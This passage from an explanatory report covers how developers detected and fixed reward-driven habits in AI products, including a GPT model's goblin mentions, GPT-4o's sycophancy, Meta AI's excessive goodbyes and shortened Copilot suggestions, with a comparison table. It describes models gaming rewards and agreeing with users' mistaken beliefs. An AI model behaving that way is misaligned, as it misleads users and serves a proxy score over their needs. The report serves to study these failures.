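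OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress goblin mentions.

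### How developers noticed the problems and what they changed

The main cases differ in how quickly the developer acted and in what it corrected.

| System | What revealed the problem | Time to correction | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Expert testers before launch, then public complaints | About five days from the start of the launch | The system prompt and the release, then the launch process |
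| Meta AI | Researchers reading responses and counting "bye" | Not reported | The weight on hearts |
| Copilot completions | Programmers' complaints about short suggestions; not reported for comments | Not reported | The measures of success and the reward |
| Composer | Monitoring of how often it edited code; not reported for broken calls | Not reported | The reward |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Complaints from users and staff, then word counts | About four months from the first count to the end of the Nerdy personality | The reward, the training data and Codex's instructions |

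When developers have reported how they found a problem, the evidence came from something other than the score that training was meant to raise. Users gave Meta's chatbot more hearts while it said goodbye too often, and GPT-4o did well in A/B tests while its testers had doubts. Developers found the problems by reading responses, listening to complaints or tracking a quantity that the reward didn't measure. A habit that these methods missed, such as a slight tendency to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about medicine, could remain in a product without the developer ever explaining it publicly.

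Meta randomly assigned users to versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, so the extra hearts and goodbyes almost certainly came from that weight. The other accounts describe successive changes to a live product, where other updates and changes in what users ask for could also affect the figures.

Restoring an earlier release is the quickest remedy if the developer has a good one. It protects users while the developer looks for the cause, but it doesn't change the training process. Changing the reward deals with the cause, but creature words had also got into the examples used to train GPT-5.5, so a developer may have to clean the data as well.
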